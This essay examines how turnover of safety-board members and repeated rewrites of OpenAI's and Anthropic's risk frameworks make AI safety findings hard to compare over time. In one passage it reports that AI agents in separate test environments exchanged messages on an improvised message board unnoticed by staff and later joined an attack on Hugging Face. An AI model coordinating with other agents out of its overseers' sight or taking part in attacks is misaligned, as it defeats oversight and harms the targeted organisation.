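Turnover on this scale was normal. For any two surveys a year apart between 1992 and 2006, an average of 43 or 44 forecasters answered at least one, and only about 25 answered both. This turnover matters because forecasters differ from one another in lasting ways. Engelberg and colleagues found that a forecaster's uncertainty about inflation had a correlation of 0.55 with the same person's uncertainty four years later. Central forecasts of inflation were less persistent, with a correlation of 0.48 after one year and 0.11 after four.

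They then recalculated the yearly changes using only people who had answered both surveys. The typical inflation forecast moved almost exactly as it had in the full panel, so turnover had barely distorted that result. It did distort the changes in uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the full panel seemed to become less certain about inflation, while the forecasters who stayed became more certain.

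An AI board is more exposed to both effects, since one person makes up 20% of a board of five but only 3% of a panel of 34. The result on uncertainty is more worrying. Whether a board says it "cannot rule out" a danger depends largely on how sure its members feel, which seems to be a stable trait. A company could therefore start or stop making such findings simply because cautious members had replaced confident ones, or the reverse.

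Giving more weight to members with good records won't easily fix this. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) tested a range of weighting methods on 14 economic series from the same survey, and most did worse than a plain average. The more elaborate methods need forecasters with long, overlapping records and exclude everyone else. Correcting the average for its past bias worked better. For example, if a panel's average has usually been too low, one can raise it by the usual amount. When Capistrán and Timmermann applied this correction only where past data clearly favoured it, they beat the plain average on close to half of the series. I would be wary of using it on a board of five, though, because the past bias may have come from a member who has just left.

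Capistrán and Timmermann also checked who dropped out. Long-serving forecasters were less likely to leave, but the link between poor accuracy and leaving was very weak, so a company can't count on turnover to remove its bad judges. On a safety board, departures may depend on opinions instead. Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned in protest, and resignations of this kind remove objectors from the next vote.

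### Knowledge that leaves with people

In 1995 Linda Argote and colleagues published an experiment in which three-person groups folded paper figures over six periods. In some groups, the researchers replaced one member each period. All the groups improved with practice, but those that kept the same members produced more, and their lead grew. Turnover did less damage when the figures were complicated. The researchers attributed this to groups continually finding better methods for those figures, so that part of what a departing member knew was already out of date.

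Some of what an AI board's members know goes out of date quickly, because a test can become too easy within months. A member's memory of why the board distrusted a particular argument two models ago stays useful longer, and the next capabilities report may not include those reasons.

Groups also depend on their members knowing who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. In *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (2007), Kyle Lewis and colleagues studied how turnover affects this system. Groups that replaced one member did worse than both stable groups and groups in which everybody was new. The remaining members had kept a division of labour built around the person who left, and they expected the newcomer to fit into it. A follow-up study suggested that groups could avoid this if the old members first considered what each of them knew. A safety board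 that replaces a virologist with a security engineer could make the same mistake, with everyone still assuming that somebody else is checking the biology.

The damage also seems to depend on which members can communicate with each other. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, had 109 groups of four build a small program, communicating only by text message. In some groups all members could message each other, while in others all messages went through one central member. After a 30-minute practice session, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups. The newcomer had read the same training materials but had never used the programming tool. The groups then built the program and spent a few minutes proposing improvements to it.

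| Estimated effect of replacing one member | Everyone writes to everyone | Messages go through one person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program (average 2.0) | 0.7 more | 1.6 fewer |
| Workable new ideas (average 4.4) | 1.3 fewer | 1.4 more |

The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant, but the estimates of harm to the open groups were imprecise. Argote and colleagues think newcomers to the centralised groups could see at once how the group worked. Those groups did send a larger share of their messages to the newcomer.

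On this evidence, a board that works mainly through its chair might absorb new members more easily. It would be at a disadvantage when its membership was stable, because stable centralised groups proposed fewer ideas than stable open ones and their members knew less about one another's expertise. Both differences would probably be smaller at a company, where colleagues can talk in the corridor, as the students could not.

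### What newcomers bring

The centralised groups did better with a newcomer than without one, and other studies have found similar benefits on tasks that need new ideas. Argote and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Wells and Pelz in which turnover improved the work of groups of scientists. In *Membership Matters*, Arrow and McGrath (1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people. Groups performed better when they received a temporary "guest", and also when they had unplanned changes such as absences. An absent member brings no information, so part of the benefit may come from the break in routine.

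Newcomers can also disrupt a comfortable agreement. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) asked groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority to solve a murder mystery, and then added a fourth person. Groups found the murderer 60% of the time when the newcomer was an outsider, compared with 29% when the newcomer came from their own house. Yet the groups with an outsider were less confident in their answers, so a company that judged its review board by how confident and harmonious its meetings felt could end up preferring a less accurate board.

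None of these experiments involved judging a risk. Nobody has measured how turnover affects the accuracy of AI safety determinations, and companies have published too few checkable forecasts to make that possible. The closest evidence comes from economics. *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021) compared people who were joining or leaving the Philadelphia survey with regular participants, using 96 surveys from 1991 to 2014.

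Newcomers were as accurate as regulars when they forecast a single figure for economic growth. They did worse when they had to assign probabilities to a range of possible inflation rates, especially assuming they needed several rounds to learn. People about to leave made worse forecasts of growth in the current quarter, with an average squared error about 50% higher than normal. They may have been weaker forecasters or have stopped trying. Some of these differences shrank or vanished once Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals, and a typical survey had only 1.4 joiners and 1.4 leavers, so the details are tentative.

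Stating probabilities seems to take practice. If boards start writing their findings as forecasts, a new member could practise on questions whose answers will be known within weeks before giving probabilities for a finding.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

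OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin notes that the two sides agree on the arrangement and disagree mainly about whether three leaders who report to the same person still count as a team.

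Several senior people at OpenAI left or changed roles at around the same time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the departures of Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February and led the Preparedness team, moved to work on the safety of self-improving AI, according to a second ETV Bharat report (2026, in Hindi). That report also lists three safety teams that OpenAI had closed earlier: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment.

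The loss of knowledge was probably smaller than the headlines implied, because most of the people who ran the tests still worked there. The experiments on groups suggest that a reorganisation can also do subtler harm by disrupting people's sense of who knows what, even if nobody leaves. Constantin similarly writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Some dangers fall across the new teams' areas, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to get dangerous biological data.

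But even one central team had not guaranteed that anyone would fully understand what was happening. Not For Private Gain reports that a team at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Nobody understood what this meant at the time, and some of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though the Preparedness team still existed throughout those weeks.

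About a week after the reported change, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. This was a more alarming finding than for any earlier model, so there is no sign that the reshuffle made the company more lenient, though that can't be ruled out because the model, the tests and some of the people all changed together. OpenAI's announcements about Astra didn't name the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so outsiders can't tell whether the same people judged Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

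Turnover elsewhere has been at least as fast. The US government's testing centre went through two directors between April and July, and METR lost its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation when OpenAI dismissed staff in the autumn.

### A committee with no continuing members

The clearest case of a board losing all its members at once comes from medicine. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. Two days later he named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. Kennedy argued that the old committee had conflicts of interest and approved vaccines too readily, and that a "clean sweep" would restore public trust.

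The new members soon changed the committee's earlier advice. In June they voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to recommend only those flu vaccines that don't contain the preservative thimerosal. In December, after Kennedy had added more members, the committee voted 8 to 3 to end the 1991 recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. It left the decision to parents and doctors for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

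The committee's votes can't show whether the evidence changed or only the members did. When some members stay on a board, their change of opinion gives a rough idea of how far new evidence would have moved everyone else. This committee had no continuing members, so *s* is zero and the formula attributes the entire change to composition, including any change the old members would have made after reading the same studies.

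The American Academy of Pediatrics, whose experts had access to the same research, kept its advice to vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B. The 17 dismissed members also criticised the shake-up in a medical journal. This strongly suggests that most of the change in the committee's advice came from replacing its members. It doesn't by itself refute Kennedy's claim that the old committee was biased, which one has to judge on the medical evidence. But replacing every member at once makes it much harder for the public to recognise a real scientific advance, if there is one.

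### How to limit the damage

Staggered terms are the usual remedy. If a board replaces a fifth of its members each year, the change in membership can shift the board's average that year by no more than a fifth of the gap between the newcomers' average and that of the people they replace. Members of the vaccine committee served overlapping four-year terms, and Kennedy's department said that without the dismissals the administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. The staggered terms worked as intended until Kennedy dismissed every member. An AI company that staggered terms would also need some protection against dismissal. SAG's one-year terms offer little continuity unless leadership renews them.

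Overlap between old and new members preserves more knowledge and makes the composition effect easy to measure. Before newcomers read the board's last determination, the company could give them the evidence behind it and ask for their own estimates. If F and G put the old model at 5% where D and E had said 20% and 40%, everyone would know the size of the effect before the next model arrived. The newcomers would also have formed their own opinions before their colleagues could influence them. This takes perhaps a day per person, and I would try it before other remedies.

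Written reasons help if they cover what the board rejected as well as what it decided. Each departing member could leave a short memo listing unresolved doubts, tests they no longer trust and a final probability for every open forecast. The company could still score those forecasts after the member left. Clements' result on leavers is a reason to collect the memos early, before members lose interest. A memo won't capture some kinds of knowledge, such as a tester's sense of when a model is performing below its ability, so the company should also keep paying former members to answer questions.

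Finally, a company could publish the continuing members' estimates separately from the board's total. The Philadelphia bank has occasionally done something close to this. In early 2007 it told readers that new panellists with lower inflation forecasts had contributed to a fall in the panel's long-term figure. On a small board, readers could use the separate figures to work out a single newcomer's estimate. That isn't a problem for a board that already publishes named reasons, and a board that protects its members' anonymity could give the figures to an outside evaluator instead.

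The comparison should be between consecutive determinations, not with an original group. In 2004 the Philadelphia bank's staff considered following a fixed panel of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that no one had answered them all.

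## What happens when a board's task is redefined

If a company changes the question its board must answer, the board's earlier and later findings may not be comparable, even if its members stay the same. If "not reached" meant one thing in February and another in November, two findings of "not reached" don't show that the models stayed below a fixed threshold. Companies often change their definitions. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

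### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Why findings stop being comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which dangers count | OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 | "No threshold reached" covers fewer dangers than before |
| Threshold: how much is too much | Anthropic replaced a test of junior researchers' work with one of the pace of progress | A model can cross the old line but not the new one, or the reverse |
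| Consequence: what a finding triggers | Anthropic ended its automatic pause in February 2026 | The board has more or less to lose by making the same finding |
| Power: who can act on it | In 2025 OpenAI's framework stopped mentioning that leadership would consult the board of directors about who sits on its Safety Advisory Group | The same words come from people with different reasons to be cautious |

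Changes of scope and threshold are the easiest to correct for. Suppose a board puts the yearly risk from a company's models at 2%, counting only disasters that kill thousands. A year later it counts any incident with more than 50 deaths and reports 6%. Readers would think the risk had tripled. If the board also worked out the new figure under the old definition and got 1.5%, they would know that the risk of the largest disasters had fallen. The reported change splits into two parts:

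reported change = (new models − old models, under the old definition) + (new definition − old definition, for the new models).

Here that is −0.5 + 4.5, or 4 percentage points. The definitions of harm in OpenAI's two current frameworks differ by about this much.

Changing what happens after a finding can make a board's later findings incomparable with its earlier ones, even if the wording of the threshold stays the same. At the cost ratio of 99 used earlier, a board should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the company then requires a pause after the finding, and the pause costs ten times as much as the old precaution, the threshold probability rises to about 9% (10/109). A board that estimates a 5% probability of danger would make the finding under the old rules but not under the new ones.

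### The Doomsday Clock

The readings in an older series, from outside AI, stopped being comparable in this way. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb, put a clock on its cover to show how close humanity was to nuclear catastrophe. The artist set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973, and a board of experts later took over.

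In 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, the Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight. In 2007 the board counted climate change for the first time and moved the Clock from seven minutes to five. It has since added biological threats and new technologies, including AI. In January 2026 it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

Nobody can tell from these settings whether nuclear war was more likely in 2026 than in 1953. Adding a danger can only move the hands closer to midnight, so the Clock could reach its closest setting ever even if the nuclear danger had fallen. The board had good reason to widen its task, since a clock about threats to humanity would seem odd if it ignored the climate, but it could have published a nuclear-only setting beside the new one. The series was also hard to check from the start, because the *Bulletin*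 never defined what probability a minute represented.

### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

The first *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, December 2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. In April 2025 it changed nearly all of the framework at once.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
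|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| One route to Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Such attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
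| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| If rivals release dangerous models without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, under conditions |

Some of this was an improvement. OpenAI had planned to score a model after safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected version. In 2025 it called that approach flawed and chose to assess each safeguard separately. A protected model that refuses the questions in a test may still help an attacker who words them differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the new structure more sensible but objected that the framework didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

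The Critical level became easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In 2023, one route to Critical in cybersecurity required a model to break into all software, which perhaps no model will ever do. Under that wording, Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system would probably have counted only as High. A second route, devising new kinds of attack from a general goal, kept its wording. In biology, a model was Critical in 2023 if it gave "anyone", even someone without training, meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The 2025 definition leaves this out.

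OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, argues that these levels helped people think about how capable different models were. A rise from low to medium used to warn outsiders that a model was getting closer to the High threshold. Now a model at either level would be rated "not High".

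#### Persuasion leaves and returns

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the danger didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Thezvi objected that a need for action by society doesn't excuse the company from acting too. The old critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which sounds like a severe harm.

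Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back a related danger under the name "harmful manipulation". Its return is welcome, but OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion in February 2025, and a reader still can't tell how that rating relates to anything in the 2026 document.

#### The rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, while it was still gathering evidence about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one.

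In late September OpenAI was still revising its framework to codify its new practices, and it had apparently not published the new version by early December. It therefore judged Astra by rules it had already decided to replace. When the new version comes out, readers should check whether Astra would still be Critical under it, and whether a Critical finding would still require a halt.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

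| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | It splits its threshold in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the entry-level threshold |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of the policy asks whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 explains that this means a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity |
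| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 takes effect, with further changes to the definition |
| 2 November 2026 | The company may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It has met the threshold, on the basis of what it expects |

In February, Anthropic judged whether one model could do a junior researcher's job, while in November it judged how fast the whole company was moving and would move with models it hadn't yet finished. The change in its finding from "does not cross" to "met" therefore doesn't measure how much AI improved in those nine months.

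The April clarification mattered because it ruled out reading the threshold as a doubling of productivity, the reading under which the threshold was closest. In the staff survey on Opus 4.6, estimates of the gain in personal productivity ran as high as 700%, and a doubling is a gain of 100%. By at least one participant's estimate, the company would already have passed a productivity threshold. Anthropic wrote that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, which is fair, since the February wording was about progress.

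The baseline changed too. Version 3.0 compared the pace of progress with that of 2018 to 2024. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the current policy as comparing the pace with both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In August the company was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, so the 2025 pace may now count as part of the baseline. If progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024, at 1.5 in 2025 and at 2.4 now, the present pace would be 2.4 times the old baseline but only 1.6 times the new one, and the two tests would give different results for the same research.

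#### The finding of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed the finding in the prospectus for its public share offering. The first version, dated 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred. It also warned that day that it might soon meet the threshold, and Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that it based this warning on estimates and expectations about future models. Eight days later Anthropic declared the threshold met.

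The day before, on 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the later finding, which rests on expected acceleration, because the policy allows that to count.

Acting on expectations makes sense here because the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores. A company that waits for the scores will always act late. But outsiders can't check the finding yet. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR, which had measured the company's pace, couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them. One sentence giving a probability and a date would have let outsiders score the finding later.

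The choice of document may have influenced the finding. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk in its prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to warn too much. A system card comes out with a product the company wants people to use, so the company may have reason to warn too little. Neither incentive makes the finding wrong. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where most people interested in safety would look.

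#### What the finding triggers

The 2025 policy required Anthropic, if a model crossed the entry-level threshold, to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. Under the current policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

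Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the November finding because the consequences were lighter, since it had seen the burden of the old safeguards as a reason to hold back. If so, the finding is partly a benefit of the rewrite. A company will tend to declare a threshold late if doing so stops its work, and on time if doing so mainly requires reports and plans. A threshold that mainly requires reports and plans therefore gives the public better information, though it offers less protection.

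### The end of the automatic pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, calls this the only commitment that bound the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed it in February 2026 and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Time* magazine reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

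Anthropic argued that no company could provide the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. It cited a RAND Corporation report, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable spies was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company chose to publish ambitious goals and grade its own progress. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

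Openly dropping a promise is better than keeping a meaningless version of it, and the world may gain little safety if one careful company stops while its rivals continue. But an automatic pause is useful mainly when a company would rather not stop, and a company that decides case by case loses that protection. It also loses a bargaining position, because rivals and governments could treat the old promise as fixed.

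Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause. InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down voluntarily, at least briefly, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if safety required a year's delay while a competitor was about to overtake it.

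### Better definitions or cheaper ones?

Companies say they change definitions because they learn, while critics say they do so when the old definitions become burdensome. Both can be true of the same change. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said short intervals led to rushed work, which is plausible. The extension also allowed a model to improve for twice as long before anyone had to test it again.

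If a company changes its rules because of what it has learned, it should tighten them about as often as it loosens them, even when a model is close to the limit. The table lists seven changes from both companies' histories.

| Change | Direction | How close was the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends the interval between tests, October 2024 | Looser | It had just missed a deadline |
| Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, March 2025 | Stricter | Distant |
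| OpenAI makes Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity, April 2025 | Stricter | Distant; it first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026 |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | Close; GPT-4.5 had the highest rating that still allowed release |
| Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before it first applied the standard |
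| Anthropic ends the automatic pause, February 2026 | Looser | Close; two weeks earlier it had called ruling out the research threshold increasingly difficult |
| OpenAI requires more monitoring and security during training, August 2026 | Stricter | Close; it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |

Four of the five changes made close to a line loosened the rules, but this may not be a sign of bad faith. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, at least four out of five would loosen them 19% of the time. A different selection of changes might also show a weaker pattern. And people mostly discover that a definition doesn't work when they have to apply it, so we should expect many honest corrections close to the line.

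The May 2025 change is the hardest to defend on timing alone. Anthropic's standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders in general. Perhaps the company had found that it couldn't protect against them in time. That would be new knowledge about how hard it is to protect against these insiders, but it wouldn't make a theft by one of them any less dangerous.

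Better evidence would come from three places:

- **Drafts with dates.** If staff proposed a looser definition before anyone had seen the new model's results, the results can't have been the reason.
- **The case against the change.** OpenAI's 2023 framework required anyone proposing a change to summarise the evidence on both sides. The 2025 version doesn't repeat this requirement.
- **The choices of people with nothing to gain.** If independent experts adopt the same definition, it is probably an improvement. The EU's Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which counts somewhat against OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion.

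Infobae reported that on 2 November Anthropic was considering an update to its policy to keep humans in charge of developing its frontier models. An update now would come after the company declared the threshold met. A stricter rule would be good evidence for the learning explanation, because it would slow the company when speed is most valuable.

### How to keep findings comparable

The most useful remedy is to judge each new model under both the old and the new definition for a while. Statisticians routinely do this. Before the US government changed the questions behind its unemployment rate in 1994, it ran the new survey alongside the old one for about 18 months. This would be easier for an AI company, because most of the tests will already exist and only the judgement has to be made twice. Anthropic could ask its staff whether Mythos 5.2 could replace an entry-level researcher, as it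 asked in February, so that its judgements from before and after the change can be compared.

A year, or two major models if that takes longer, would probably be enough. The company would have to state which definition is binding, so that crossing an old threshold doesn't trigger rules the company has abandoned. Some old tests will be too easy to be worth repeating. The method works only for changes to scope and threshold, because nobody can observe what a board would have found if its finding had carried a heavier consequence. A company that changes a consequence should at least avoid changing the threshold at the same time.

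Companies can also set definitions before they see results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a safety goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same, and the company described beforehand how it would judge success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early, and the original wording is still online for comparison.

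Settling definitions before results are known is harder for capability thresholds, because a large developer always has some model in training and some early results. The developer could solve most of this problem by applying stricter definitions immediately and looser ones only to models whose training has not yet begun. It would sometimes have to keep a bad definition for one more model, which is a drawback but usually a tolerable one.

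A numerical measure would be harder to reinterpret. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has proposed basing common capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

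Dated change logs are the easiest remedy, and both companies already publish them. Anthropic also marks the altered passages in most new versions, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a log that goes back to the first version. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their legally required frameworks within 30 days. But a log includes only what its author considers worth mentioning. In 2025, OpenAI listed 12 key changes but left out that it had replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems".

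Each entry should therefore also list the earlier findings that would change under the new wording. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, that list might have taken a page. To write it, staff would have had to check each published rating, and they might have noticed that GPT-4.5's persuasion rating no longer had a matching category.
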